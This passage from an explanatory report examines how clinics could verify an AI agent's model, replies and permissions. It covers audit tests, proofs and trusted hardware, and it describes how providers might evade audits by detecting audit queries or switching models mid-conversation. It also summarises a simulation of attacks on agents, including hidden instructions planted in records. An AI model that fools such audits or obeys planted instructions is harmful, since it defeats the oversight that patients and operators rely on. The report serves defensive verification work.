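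| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. Model equality testing, calibrated on the same range of honest configurations, had no power against the main substitutes when replies were short. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

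All three weak results involve the previous release of the same model. With longer replies, that release was almost undetectable on the developer's platform. Doubling the requests to 400 and raising the substitution rate to 25% brought the test's power to only 0.07. With longer replies on another host, the same release was fairly easy to detect, so how a host runs the substitute can matter as much as which model it is.

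The result also depends on which configurations the auditor counts as honest. When Mei and colleagues left word penalties out of their configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. An endpoint that openly added its own instructions failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones, although nobody had shown that it was running the wrong model.

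### What the tests need and what they miss

API-TAIL and the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) both need the model's weights, which rules out the GPT, Claude and Gemini models on which nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index depend. An auditor can check a reseller of those models against the official endpoint, but nobody outside the company has an independent copy with which to check the official endpoint itself. As a partial solution, Gao and colleagues suggest keeping samples from the endpoint and comparing later replies with them. This can show that something has changed since the last evaluation, but not which model is running.

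The clinics can't easily run these tests, because they see only the finished agent, with the vendor's instructions already added. The vendor, or a verifier with its permission, would have to query the rented endpoint directly. Even then, hidden instructions from the provider can mislead tests that rely on text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests which of several interchangeable tools, such as three email services, a model chooses. The pattern of choices distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models. When the researchers added instructions to five unchanged models, this test gave false alarms 7% of the time, compared with 67% and 53% for two text-based tests.

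A provider may also recognise audit questions. Tian trained a simple classifier that spotted 98% of common audit questions while mistaking only 1% of real users' requests for audits. A provider with such a filter could send audits to the real model and all other requests to the cheap one. Questions like those *KBF* uses were much harder to spot, and API-TAIL can use ordinary requests.

A reseller can also cheat in long conversations by answering the first few turns with the real model and then switching to a substitute, which tends to imitate the style of the earlier replies. In Tian's experiments, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54% when Claude Haiku took over from the more expensive Claude Sonnet. Switching after the fourth of eight turns saved more than half the bill. Long conversations also change how a genuine model answers, and a test based on random numbers wrongly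 flagged a genuine Sonnet endpoint in 28% of long sessions. Tian proposes sending the same conversation to the official model several times and checking whether the reseller's reply stands out from the official ones. Over four turns, this caught 81% of substitutions with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, and it cost about 45 cents for Sonnet.

Even correctly identifying the model reveals little about the quality of its answers. All three services in *Real Money, Fake Models* passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions from a medical licensing exam, the official endpoint was right 83.82% of the time, while the three services were right about 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. The equality test found no difference at any of the three services on competition mathematics but found a difference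 at all three on harmful requests, so the result can depend on the choice of prompts. A vendor checking model X for the clinics should use questions like the ones patients send and also have someone mark the answers.

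## Proof that a stated computation was run

A statistical test can show that an endpoint probably runs model X most of the time, but the clinics can't use it to determine whether model X wrote the reply that one patient received on Tuesday afternoon. Evidence about a single reply can come from rerunning the computation, a mathematical proof of it, a chip's signed report of the software it loaded, or a notary's signed record of the exchange with the model company's server. Most of these require the model company's help, so a vendor that only rents its model can't produce them alone.

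### Running the computation again

A second party with the same model and input can rerun the model and compare the results, but honest reruns often differ. Computers hold most of a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum into many parts, and the grouping can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many other customers' requests the GPU is handling.

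The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which token a model chooses when two candidates are nearly tied. Because the model writes one token at a time, everything after that token may then be different. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random word choice switched off and gave 80 different replies.

One remedy is to remove the variation. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that fixes the GPU type, driver, software and random seed, and always combines partial sums in the same order. In 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips, every output matched to the last bit. Replies took about 1.8% longer. Outputs from an H100 never matched those from the older A100, so a checker needs the same kind of chip as the provider.

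If honest reruns always match, only disputed requests need to be rerun. In EigenAI, the operator signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the reply, and publishes it with an encrypted copy of both. Anyone can then dispute the reply during a fixed challenge period. If someone does, a committee of checkers decrypts the request inside protected hardware, reruns it and votes on whether the new reply matches the original byte for byte. The operator loses a deposit unless two-thirds of the committee find a match.

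Whether this deters cheating depends on the size of the deposit and the chance of a challenge. If *G* is what the operator gains by cheating, *S* is the deposit and *π* is the probability of a challenge, then

expected gain = (1 − π)G − πS

which is negative only when π is greater than G/(G + S). An operator that could save $10,000 by swapping the model, and has deposited $90,000, will be deterred only if the chance of a challenge is above 10%. Alves and colleagues think cheating loses money at "any reasonable challenge probability", but that probability depends on people who bother to check. If nearly everyone is honest, a checker spends money on reruns and finds nothing, so it is tempting to skip the work and report a match. *VeriLLM* (2025) calls this the Verifier's Dilemma. EigenAI's answer is to have small random groups of checkers rerun some requests, perhaps for a small bounty.

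Alves and colleagues recommend their system for actions that nobody can undo, but the clinics' refunds would have to either wait for the challenge period to end or go out before anyone could object. The clinics should also assume that the operator can read patients' messages. The paper lists the operator among the parties that never see the plain text, yet the operator runs the model and encrypts the request and reply.

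The other remedy is to allow small differences between reruns and measure them. In *TOPLOC*, the provider saves a compressed record of the largest internal values in the model's last layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the finished reply through its own copy of the model and compares the values, which should nearly match. Checking is faster than generating the reply because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. The method also works across different types of GPU. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. However, *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect small deviations such as quantisation.

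A more basic weakness is that records of internal values can show that model X processed a reply, but not that it generated the reply. A provider could write the reply with a cheap model, or by hand, then run the text through model X and save the values, and the record would pass the check.

*DiFR* proposes a way to check the choice of words too. Many serving systems pick each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total:

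zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is the noise. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they add the same noise. The checker recomputes every total and subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest one. The difference is zero when both choose the same token, which happened for over 98% of tokens. It is usually small when rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens won, and tends to be larger when another model or setting produced the token. Averaged over 300 tokens, the difference separated a model from its 4-bit quantised copy almost perfectly. Subtler changes took more text to detect. On one Qwen model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect once the researchers allowed for ordinary differences between two types of GPU.

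The checker needs the model's weights for any of these methods. Replay is therefore a good choice if the vendor uses an open-weight model. If the model is closed, only the model company, or someone it trusts with the weights, can rerun the computation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A customer can check a cryptographic proof without having the model's weights. The provider first commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them. Nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint, and the provider cannot later match it to different weights. The provider then rewrites the network as a list of equations over whole numbers, often called a circuit, with equations for each multiplication and rounding. When a request arrives, the provider runs the model, keeps the intermediate values, and produces a proof that they satisfy every equation with the committed weights. The customer checks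 the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

It may seem odd that anyone could check billions of multiplications without redoing them. Most of the work in a model is multiplying matrices, C = AB. The prover extends each matrix to a polynomial (written with a tilde) that equals the matrix at every entry but also has values in between. If the product is right, then

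C̃(r, s) = Σₖ Ã(r, k) × B̃(k, s)

at every point (r, s), including points that aren't entries of the matrix. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of points, where |F| is the number of values that each coordinate can take. By making |F| enormous, the designers ensure that a single random point will almost certainly expose the error. A procedure called sumcheck then saves the checker from adding up the right-hand side.

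*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses this approach for whole replies, and a false proof has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of being accepted. Much of the difficulty was in handling whole numbers. For speed, Sable does its arithmetic modulo a prime close to 2³¹, so numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, where three o'clock could mean 3 hours or 15. A dishonest prover could exploit that ambiguity to pass off a wrong value, so Solberg had to show that no equation in the system can ever wrap.

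The conversion to whole numbers also changes the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two Qwen3 models, the conversion lowered scores by less than two points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof covers only the converted model, so the provider has to serve that one, and anyone who tested the original has tested a slightly different model.

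Until recently, the main objection to these proofs was speed, and Alves and colleagues still considered them impractical for leading models in 2026. Sable, however, proves a whole request at once. It needed 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens on one GPU, which costs about 6 cents to rent for that long. *DiFR* repeats an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, but that estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. It was based on zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

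Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which has handled a much larger model. The table uses Solberg's figures for both systems.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens a second, in batches |
| Size of a proof | 141 MB | About 19 MB |
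| What a proof covers | Every token of the reply, including random choices | By default, one token |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |

Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the jump in scale is smaller than it looks. The row on coverage matters more to a customer. By default, a FlashProve proof shows that one token was the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional mode checks every token in a reply by a looser standard. Neither mode checks random word choice, and both would pass a reply that the provider cut short. Sable covers all of this, but each of its proofs leaks a little information about the weights. About 20,000 proofs would reveal them, which rules Sable out for a company that keeps its weights secret.

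Both systems still have high overhead. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as answering the request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compared published systems and found proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, but each system's developers reported their own figures, under different conditions. With this much overhead, a model company is unlikely to prove every appointment reminder, but it could reasonably pay a few cents for a proof when a refund is disputed.

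Checking only a random sample of the computation takes far less compute than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values, then reveals only those along a path through the network. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves randomly chosen layers. It worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, though that result comes from a single run.

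Checking a sample of a few layers will probably catch a provider that cheats to save money, because saving money requires skipping much of the computation. The check is less likely to catch a provider that wants to change one particular answer, because that provider could in principle compute nearly every layer honestly and falsify a single step. If the model has 80 layers and the check covers eight, the false step would escape detection nine times out of ten.

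### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program, even from the machine's owner, and can sign a report of what was loaded into it. The chip keeps the chain of start-up measurements in a register, which it updates as each component loads:

new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the component)

Each value depends on everything before it, so an operator who loads a different component cannot restore the expected value. To check the machine, a verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs that number and the register's value, and the verifier compares the register's value with the reference value for the approved software. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

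Sokolov tried this with an emulated security chip and a record of an agent's action. The check accepted an honest report, but rejected a report with a changed model fingerprint and an old report that was reused. It also rejected a forged record of the action, because the signature covered a hash of the real one. The emulator was ordinary software and the fingerprint didn't come from an actual model file, so the experiment tested the procedure but not the strength of any hardware. Sokolov also warns that some deployments don't measure the model file. A valid report from one of these might show that the right operating system had started, but nothing about model X.

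Hardware reports add much less running time than cryptographic proofs. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a model in a trusted execution environment takes between 1 and 1.3 times as long as running it normally, and notes that recent GPUs support this even for the best models. Developers can already, for example, run agents built with ElizaOS, a popular toolkit, on protected machines from the company Phala.

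The same hardware can keep records of how someone built and tested a model. Morrison, in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, describes software from the start-up EQTY Lab that issues a certificate for each step, recording which data and code were used, where the step ran and who ran it. Hashes link the certificates into a chain. Morrison, a former US health regulator, recalls that companies submitted test results as screenshots pasted into PDFs. In a demonstration with a medical-imaging model, EQTY Lab confirmed benchmark results without repeating the work, and an outside auditor could check them without seeing the underlying data. The company puts the extra cost at 10% of the computing bill. The clinics could use such a certificate to confirm that the vendor ran its 500 simulated conversations on version 14 of its instructions, but not that the conversations were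 good tests.

The main weakness of trusted execution environments is physical access. In 2025, several academic teams showed that a person who can open the server can place an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory and, in the worst cases, recover the keys that sign the reports. With such a key, an operator could run any model and sign a report stating that the approved one ran. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia's threat model for its H100 also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

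That position is reasonable if the worry is a remote hacker, but less reassuring if the suspect has physical access to the hardware. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern AI models in use, including verification by hardware, and found that 15 rest on technology that companies already sell. But the review also found that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates, and that no method is adequate against a highly capable state. The clinics' risk is somewhere between a cooperative company and a hostile state. A large cloud company has a lot to lose and little to gain from tampering with its own chips to save money on one customer. A signed report from an anonymous reseller with second-hand servers deserves much less weight.

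### Proof that a web service gave a particular reply

All of this assumes that whoever runs the model will help. Grigor and colleagues consider the more common case, where an agent's operator calls a commercial model over the internet. They assume the model company is honest but the operator might cheat. They report that developers have already impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. The clinics are in a similar position, because the vendor's software sits between the patient and model X and could alter messages in either direction.

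Grigor and colleagues argue that replay, cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware suit this case poorly. Replay multiplies the amount of computation and needs repeatable outputs. A cryptographic proof or a hardware report about the model has to come from the model company, which would need to change how it serves every customer. Grigor and colleagues also thought that cryptographic proofs could handle only models about the size of GPT-2, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as today's mid-sized open-weight models. Sable and FlashProve have since made that size limit obsolete.

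The vendor cannot prove a computation that ran on somebody else's machines, however fast the proofs become. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs meant to make it easier for the model company to cooperate. They require no changes to the company's normal serving software and keep its weights and hidden instructions secret. But one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, part of the secrecy argument is unfinished, and the model company would still have to produce the proofs.

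The vendor's own copies of its exchanges with the model company would prove little. Web connections use an encryption protocol called TLS, in which the server proves its identity at the start and both sides then share the session's secret keys. Anyone with those keys, including the vendor, can forge a reply that looks just like one from the server.

A web proof solves this by splitting the customer's side of the connection between two parties. The vendor's software and an independent notary open the connection together, and neither can complete it alone. The server handles it as an ordinary connection. Only the vendor can read the messages, but the notary signs a commitment to them. The vendor can later show the clinics the relevant parts while hiding its password and instructions. The clinics check those parts against the signed commitment and confirm which server sent them.

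Grigor and colleagues combine such proofs in an "Agent Identity Document", which lists an agent's model and tools and how to verify each one. To demonstrate it, they built a trading agent that fetches public market prices through a relay inside a trusted execution environment. The relay is fast but can read whatever passes through it, so the agent uses web proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which contain secrets. An authenticated trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average with this setup, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the relay.

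The delay grows with the conversation, because each call sends the whole history again.

| Model | Direct call | First message with a web proof | 32nd message with a web proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

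Grigor and colleagues say the overhead is typically below three times a direct call. That is right for short conversations, but four of the five models exceeded that limit by the 32nd message. A patient booking an appointment would seldom need 32 messages, and the vendor could shorten the history by summarising it.

A web proof is particularly good at exposing resellers who substitute cheap models, because it shows whether a reply came from the model company's own server. It doesn't show how that server produced the reply. If the company swapped model X for a smaller one, or a bug weakened model X for six weeks, every proof would still be valid.

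The notary is the other weak point. A vendor and a notary working together could fabricate any conversation, and so could a thief with the notary's key. The clinics should therefore refuse a notary that the vendor runs. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the role among several organisations or putting the notary in a trusted execution environment. The trusted execution environment added about 12% to the time in their tests. They also concede that their system doesn't prevent an operator from presenting an old proof as new or showing only the outputs it likes. For example, the vendor could ask model X the same question ten times and pass on the cheapest answer with a valid proof.

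### What a valid proof would tell the clinics

Suppose a patient writes that her chest has felt tight since the morning, and the agent offers her an appointment next Thursday. The clinics complain, and the vendor produces a full cryptographic proof that model X, with the committed weights, received this exact input and returned this exact output. The proof shows that the vendor did not swap the model or rewrite the reply.

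The reply was still wrong, and probably dangerous, but the equations describe how model X computes and not what a nurse would have done.

"This exact input" to model X includes the vendor's instructions, the earlier conversation and whatever the calendar returned, along with the patient's message. The proof shows that the model was given a calendar with a free slot on Thursday. Checking whether the slot was really free, and whether the agent then booked it, requires the clinics' own systems and the tamper-evident logs of what the agent did. One booking may also take a dozen calls to the model, and a proof of the last call provides little evidence about the others.

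The proof still rules out a swapped model and an altered reply, so the clinics can look at the input. If the vendor instructed the agent to offer the next free slot for any new symptom, the vendor has to fix that instruction. If the vendor instructed it to pass chest symptoms to a nurse, model X failed to follow the instruction, and the vendor needs another model or a rule outside the model that catches such messages.

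Proofs are also useful before anything goes wrong, because they can show that the system patients use is the one that was tested. If the fingerprint in today's proof matches the model used in the vendor's 500 simulated conversations, and the instructions match too, the test results still apply. The vendor doesn't need to prove every reply to show this. If model X has open weights, replaying a random sample of replies each week would probably be enough. If it is closed, the vendor can collect web proofs from the model company's server, but the clinics will have to trust the company about what runs behind it.

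## Credentials and permissions of an agent

Proof that a particular model wrote a reply doesn't show whom an agent works for. Suppose a patient, Ruth, tells her AI assistant to move an appointment at a clinic and ask for her $50 booking fee back. Before acting on a request from software it has never dealt with, the clinic needs to know who runs the assistant, whether Ruth sent the request, and whether she allowed the assistant to ask for money.

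The quickest way for Ruth to set this up is to give the assistant her password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this common and warns that it destroys accountability. The clinics' system would record every request as Ruth's, and nobody could later tell which ones she made herself. Companies are often no more careful with their own agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs.

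### One request from start to finish

A credential is signed data that shows who its holder is or what the holder may do. Giving Ruth's assistant a separate credential for each purpose is safer.

1. **Issue.** The company that runs the assistant creates a pair of keys. The private key signs messages and never leaves the company's machines, and anyone can use the public key to check those signatures. The company's certificate authority, the service that vouches for its agents, then signs a certificate containing the public key, the company's name and an expiry date.
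2. **Delegation.** The assistant sends Ruth to the clinics' own login page, so it never sees her password. The page asks whether the assistant may change her appointments and request refunds of up to $50. When she agrees, the clinics' server issues a token, a short signed file that lists Ruth, the assistant, the permitted actions and an expiry time an hour away. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow access" screens, works much like this.
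3. **Presentation.** The assistant sends its request with the certificate and the token. It signs the request with its private key and includes the time and a random number that it will never use again.
4. **Signature check.** The clinics' system confirms that an issuer on the clinics' list signed the certificate, that the request's signature matches the public key in it, and that the token belongs to this assistant and covers this request. It also confirms that the random number is new, because an old one would mean that somebody had copied an earlier request.
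5. **Revocation check.** The system looks up whether the company has cancelled the certificate or Ruth has withdrawn her permission.

The signature on the request makes a stolen token harder to use. NIST points out that anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, and that people often leave tokens in configuration files and logs. In this example, a thief who copied Ruth's token would also need the assistant's private key to sign the request.

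Revoking a certificate has no effect at a clinic until the clinic learns of it. If the clinics refresh their list of cancelled certificates every six hours, a stolen key could keep working for up to six hours after the company cancels its certificate. The token expires after one hour, which limits the damage even if nobody notices the theft.

Longer chains are harder. The assistant might pass the job to a scheduling agent at another company, which might pass it on again. The permissions at each handover, *k*, should stay the same or shrink:

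scopeₖ ⊆ scopeₖ₋₁

An agent with permission to request $50 could pass on permission to request $20, but never $500. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles one handover well, but there is no deployed standard for checking a whole chain of handovers.

### What people use and what is still a draft

OAuth and SPIFFE are both in everyday use. SPIFFE gives each running program a short-lived credential, which identifies the program to a service it calls but doesn't specify what the program may do. Most designs made specifically for agents are newer and less settled.

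The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has reached version 1.0. The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, according to a page by shuji-bonji in *Agent Identity*. That count doesn't show how many of them sign their agent cards, and specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the signature and the provider's name as optional fields.

To sign a card, the provider first puts its fields in a standard order and removes stray spaces, so that every copy of the card gives the same hash. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the checker then fetches the provider's public key from a web address that comes with the signature. An impostor could publish a false card with its own key and a valid signature, and the protocol doesn't specify which issuers to accept or what to do about revoked keys. The vendor blog post *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore advises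 checkers to decide both for themselves.

Another design ties an agent's identity to its tools. In Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, the problem is an agent that gains a tool after somebody has approved it, while its credentials stay valid. Zhou's certificates contain a hash of the agent's complete tool list, and the checker allows access only if

hash(tools the agent has now) = hash(tools in the certificate)

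If the vendor of the clinics' agent added an email tool, the hashes would no longer match, and the agent would lose access until a person approved a new certificate. The basic check takes about 97 microseconds. A slower version, which takes 13.8 milliseconds, lets an agent prove facts about its tools without showing the whole list to a competitor.

The check is weaker for tools whose code is private, because Zhou hashes only their public description, such as the name, version and request format. A tool's operator could therefore change what the tool does without changing the hash. The checker also hashes the list it receives, and a dishonest vendor could presumably send the old list. Zhou's certificates are a research design, not a product the clinics' vendor could adopt now.

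Shopping agents need something similar, because a card dispute can depend on whether the customer authorised the purchase. Visa and Mastercard have each announced schemes to help merchants recognise approved agents. The closest work to a standard that isn't tied to one network is probably at FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys. NIST reports that FIDO is in the early stages of exploring authenticators that link an agent to its user's identity.

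NIST has finished its general guidance but not its guidance for agents. In September 2026 it published final guidelines on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026), which cover how to issue, verify and revoke them, according to Jadhav (2026), *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. Its agent project began in February with a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST is still asking for comments on the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which lists a draft project description as a future step. The project may also be of little help with Ruth's assistant, because it excludes external agents from untrusted sources, according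 to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is at a similar stage. Its WIMSE project is extending the ideas behind SPIFFE to programs that work across several systems. Otsuka and colleagues count WIMSE and SPIFFE together as ready for use, but WIMSE's credential formats were still drafts in 2026, and NIST calls it emerging. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a system in which competing registrars would issue identities, with the highest trust level for agents on machines with security hardware. Internet-Drafts are not standards, and almost anyone can submit one.

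Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's 127th meeting. One session there, on delegation and traceability, was still a "Birds of a Feather" session, which is held before a working group exists. Flanagan also asks what an agent's identity reveals about the person behind it. If Ruth's assistant showed the same permanent identifier to the clinics, a pharmacy and an insurer, they could combine their records on her without asking her name.

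| Design | What it can show the clinics | What it leaves out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 token | Ruth allowed this assistant to do these things | Longer chains of agents | Standard, widely used |
| SPIFFE credential | Which running program is calling | What it may do | In use; WIMSE extensions are drafts |
| Signed A2A card | Who published the agent's description | Whether the description is true | Protocol released; signing is optional |
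| Certificate with a tool list | The agent's listed tools haven't changed since approval | Hidden changes inside private tools | Research design |
| FIDO agent authenticator | Which user an agent belongs to | Not yet settled | Early work |
| Agent Identity Registry | Who registered the agent, and at what trust level | What Ruth allowed it to do | Internet-Draft |
| NIST agent project | Nothing yet | Agents from untrusted sources | Collecting comments |

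### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Hardly anyone has measured how many attacks such credentials would stop. Nguyen and Husain (2026) tried to in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, using a simulation of eight university-like organisations. Each had five agents: one each for admissions, financial aid, student records and advising, plus a liaison that dealt with outsiders.

ATI adds five layers around the agents. The first checks that a known key signed the request. The second checks the certificate, its expiry date and whether the issuer has the right to vouch for that organisation. The third compares the agent's model, one of its tools and its system prompt with approved versions. The fourth applies permission rules each time an agent reads or writes a record. The fifth keeps a signed log but does not block anything.

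Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks, each in five wordings, on five models, and ran each combination three times. They started with no protection and added one layer of it at a time. Five AI judges voted on whether each attempt had failed. The table gives the percentage of attempts stopped for eight of the 14 attacks.

| Attack | No protection | All blocking layers |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credential asks for a student's grades | 20 | 100 |
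| Impostor presents a certificate nobody can verify | 53 | 100 |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0 | 100 |
| Someone alters the agent's system prompt | 27 | 100 |
| Someone resubmits an approval already processed | 15 | 75 |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15 | 71 |
| Advising notes contain a hidden instruction | 51 | 52 |
| A request combines private data from two offices | 31 | 32 |

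Across all 14 attacks, the average rose from 43% to 84%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with ATI (92%) as without it (91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request, so speed and convenience are not good reasons to skip them.

The 84% average reflects the choice of attacks more than how safe an agent would be. A check at the entrance could catch eight of the attacks outright, and ATI stopped all eight every time. Two more were subject to a permission rule and failed about three-quarters of the time. For the other four, which include hidden instructions and a compromised agent, the average share stopped rose from about 56% to 58%, well within the 10 to 25 points of noise that Nguyen and Husain report.

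Detecting the replaced model is the most useful result for the clinics. The substitute did its job normally, so only the comparison with the approved version revealed the replacement.

ATI's most distinctive feature is that a receiving organisation can check which model, tools and prompt the caller is running, but the experiment didn't test this check between organisations. The software that Nguyen and Husain released includes the feature, while their results come from a separate simulation in which everything ran in one process. In that simulation, the third layer checked only the first agent that a request reached. In the released software, the report of what the caller is running comes from the caller's own machine, so a dishonest operator could falsify it unless a trusted execution environment signed it.

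Nguyen and Husain also didn't measure theft of a private key, how fast news of a revoked certificate spreads, or performance under heavy load. The attacks involved only two of the eight organisations. Some of the unprotected runs may have included empty replies from models, which makes the baseline figures less certain. The five models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by late 2026. Their age matters little for the entrance checks, which don't depend on the model, but a newer model might well resist hidden instructions at a different rate.

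### Identity, permission and action

Even a perfect entrance check wouldn't tell the clinics whether Ruth's refund was authorized or whether it was paid correctly. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argue that evidence of identity, evidence of authorization and evidence of execution support three separate claims. The certificate shows that the request came from Ruth's assistant, but not that the clinics' policy allows this refund, for this amount, today. Even if the policy does allow it, the payment system might not have sent the right amount, such as $500 instead of $50.

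They propose a cryptographic proof for the middle claim. It would be valid only if four conditions hold together:

valid = right agent ∧ right request ∧ right circumstances ∧ policy satisfied

The proof has to cover the exact request, because otherwise an agent could obtain a proof for a $50 refund and attach it to a request for $5,000. The details can stay private, so the vendor's agent could in principle prove that an authorised manager had approved a refund without revealing which manager. In the prototype, a proof took about a third of a second to produce and slightly less to check. The prototype doesn't yet cover the circumstances of a request, and nobody independent has audited its cryptography.

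Circumstances can change between authorisation and payment. Suppose the system authorises Ruth's refund at 2:00 because she has cancelled, she rebooks at 2:05, and the payment goes out at 2:10. Every credential and proof was valid at 2:00, but the reason for the refund no longer held at 2:10. The clinics can shorten the gap between check and payment by checking again just before they pay, but they still need the payment system's records to know what happened.

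### Proving a permission rule

Formal verification has had little success with whole agents, but it suits permission rules much better. A small, ordinary program, or gate, can enforce the rules between the agent and, for example, a payment system. A proof that the gate enforces them covers every request the agent could send, so nobody has to predict what the agent will ask for.

Take the rule that the clinics' agent may not refund more than $200 without a human's approval. For any refund request *r*, the gate must satisfy

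pay(r) ⇒ amount(r) ≤ 200 ∨ approved(r)

That is, if the gate pays, the amount is at most $200 or a person has approved that request. A verification program translates the gate's code into logic and searches for a request that breaks the rule:

pay(r) ∧ amount(r) > 200 ∧ ¬approved(r)

Suppose the programmer stored approvals by patient instead of by refund. The search would find that a manager's approval of $250 for Ruth in May also lets through a $900 refund in June. If the programmer fixes the code and a second search shows that no such request exists, the rule holds for every amount and wording, including those that 500 simulated conversations would never have reached.

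Now suppose Ruth's assistant requests a $150 refund at two o'clock and another at three. Each request is below the limit, so the gate pays both. The clinics cared about the total, and they have now refunded $300 without anyone's approval. The proof is still correct because the rule covered only single refunds.

They could rewrite it to include what the patient has already received that day:

pay(r) ⇒ paid today(patient) + amount(r) ≤ 200 ∨ approved(r)

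The first request passes, since 0 + 150 is below 200. The second would bring the total to 300, so it waits for a person. But the gate now has to keep a record of what it has paid today, which creates a new way to fail. If both requests arrive at the same time, the gate may read "paid today" as zero for both and pay both. A proof that covers only one request at a time would miss this, so the programmer has to make the gate finish one request before starting the next, and prove that it does.

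The new rule still allows $200 a day, or $1,400 a week. It also delays a legitimate refund when the clinics have mistakenly charged someone $150 twice. A weekly limit would catch more abuse but delay refunds to more honest patients. A limit per payment card would catch someone who uses several patient accounts, but might also block a mother with three children. The clinics can't determine mathematically which of these limits they should want.

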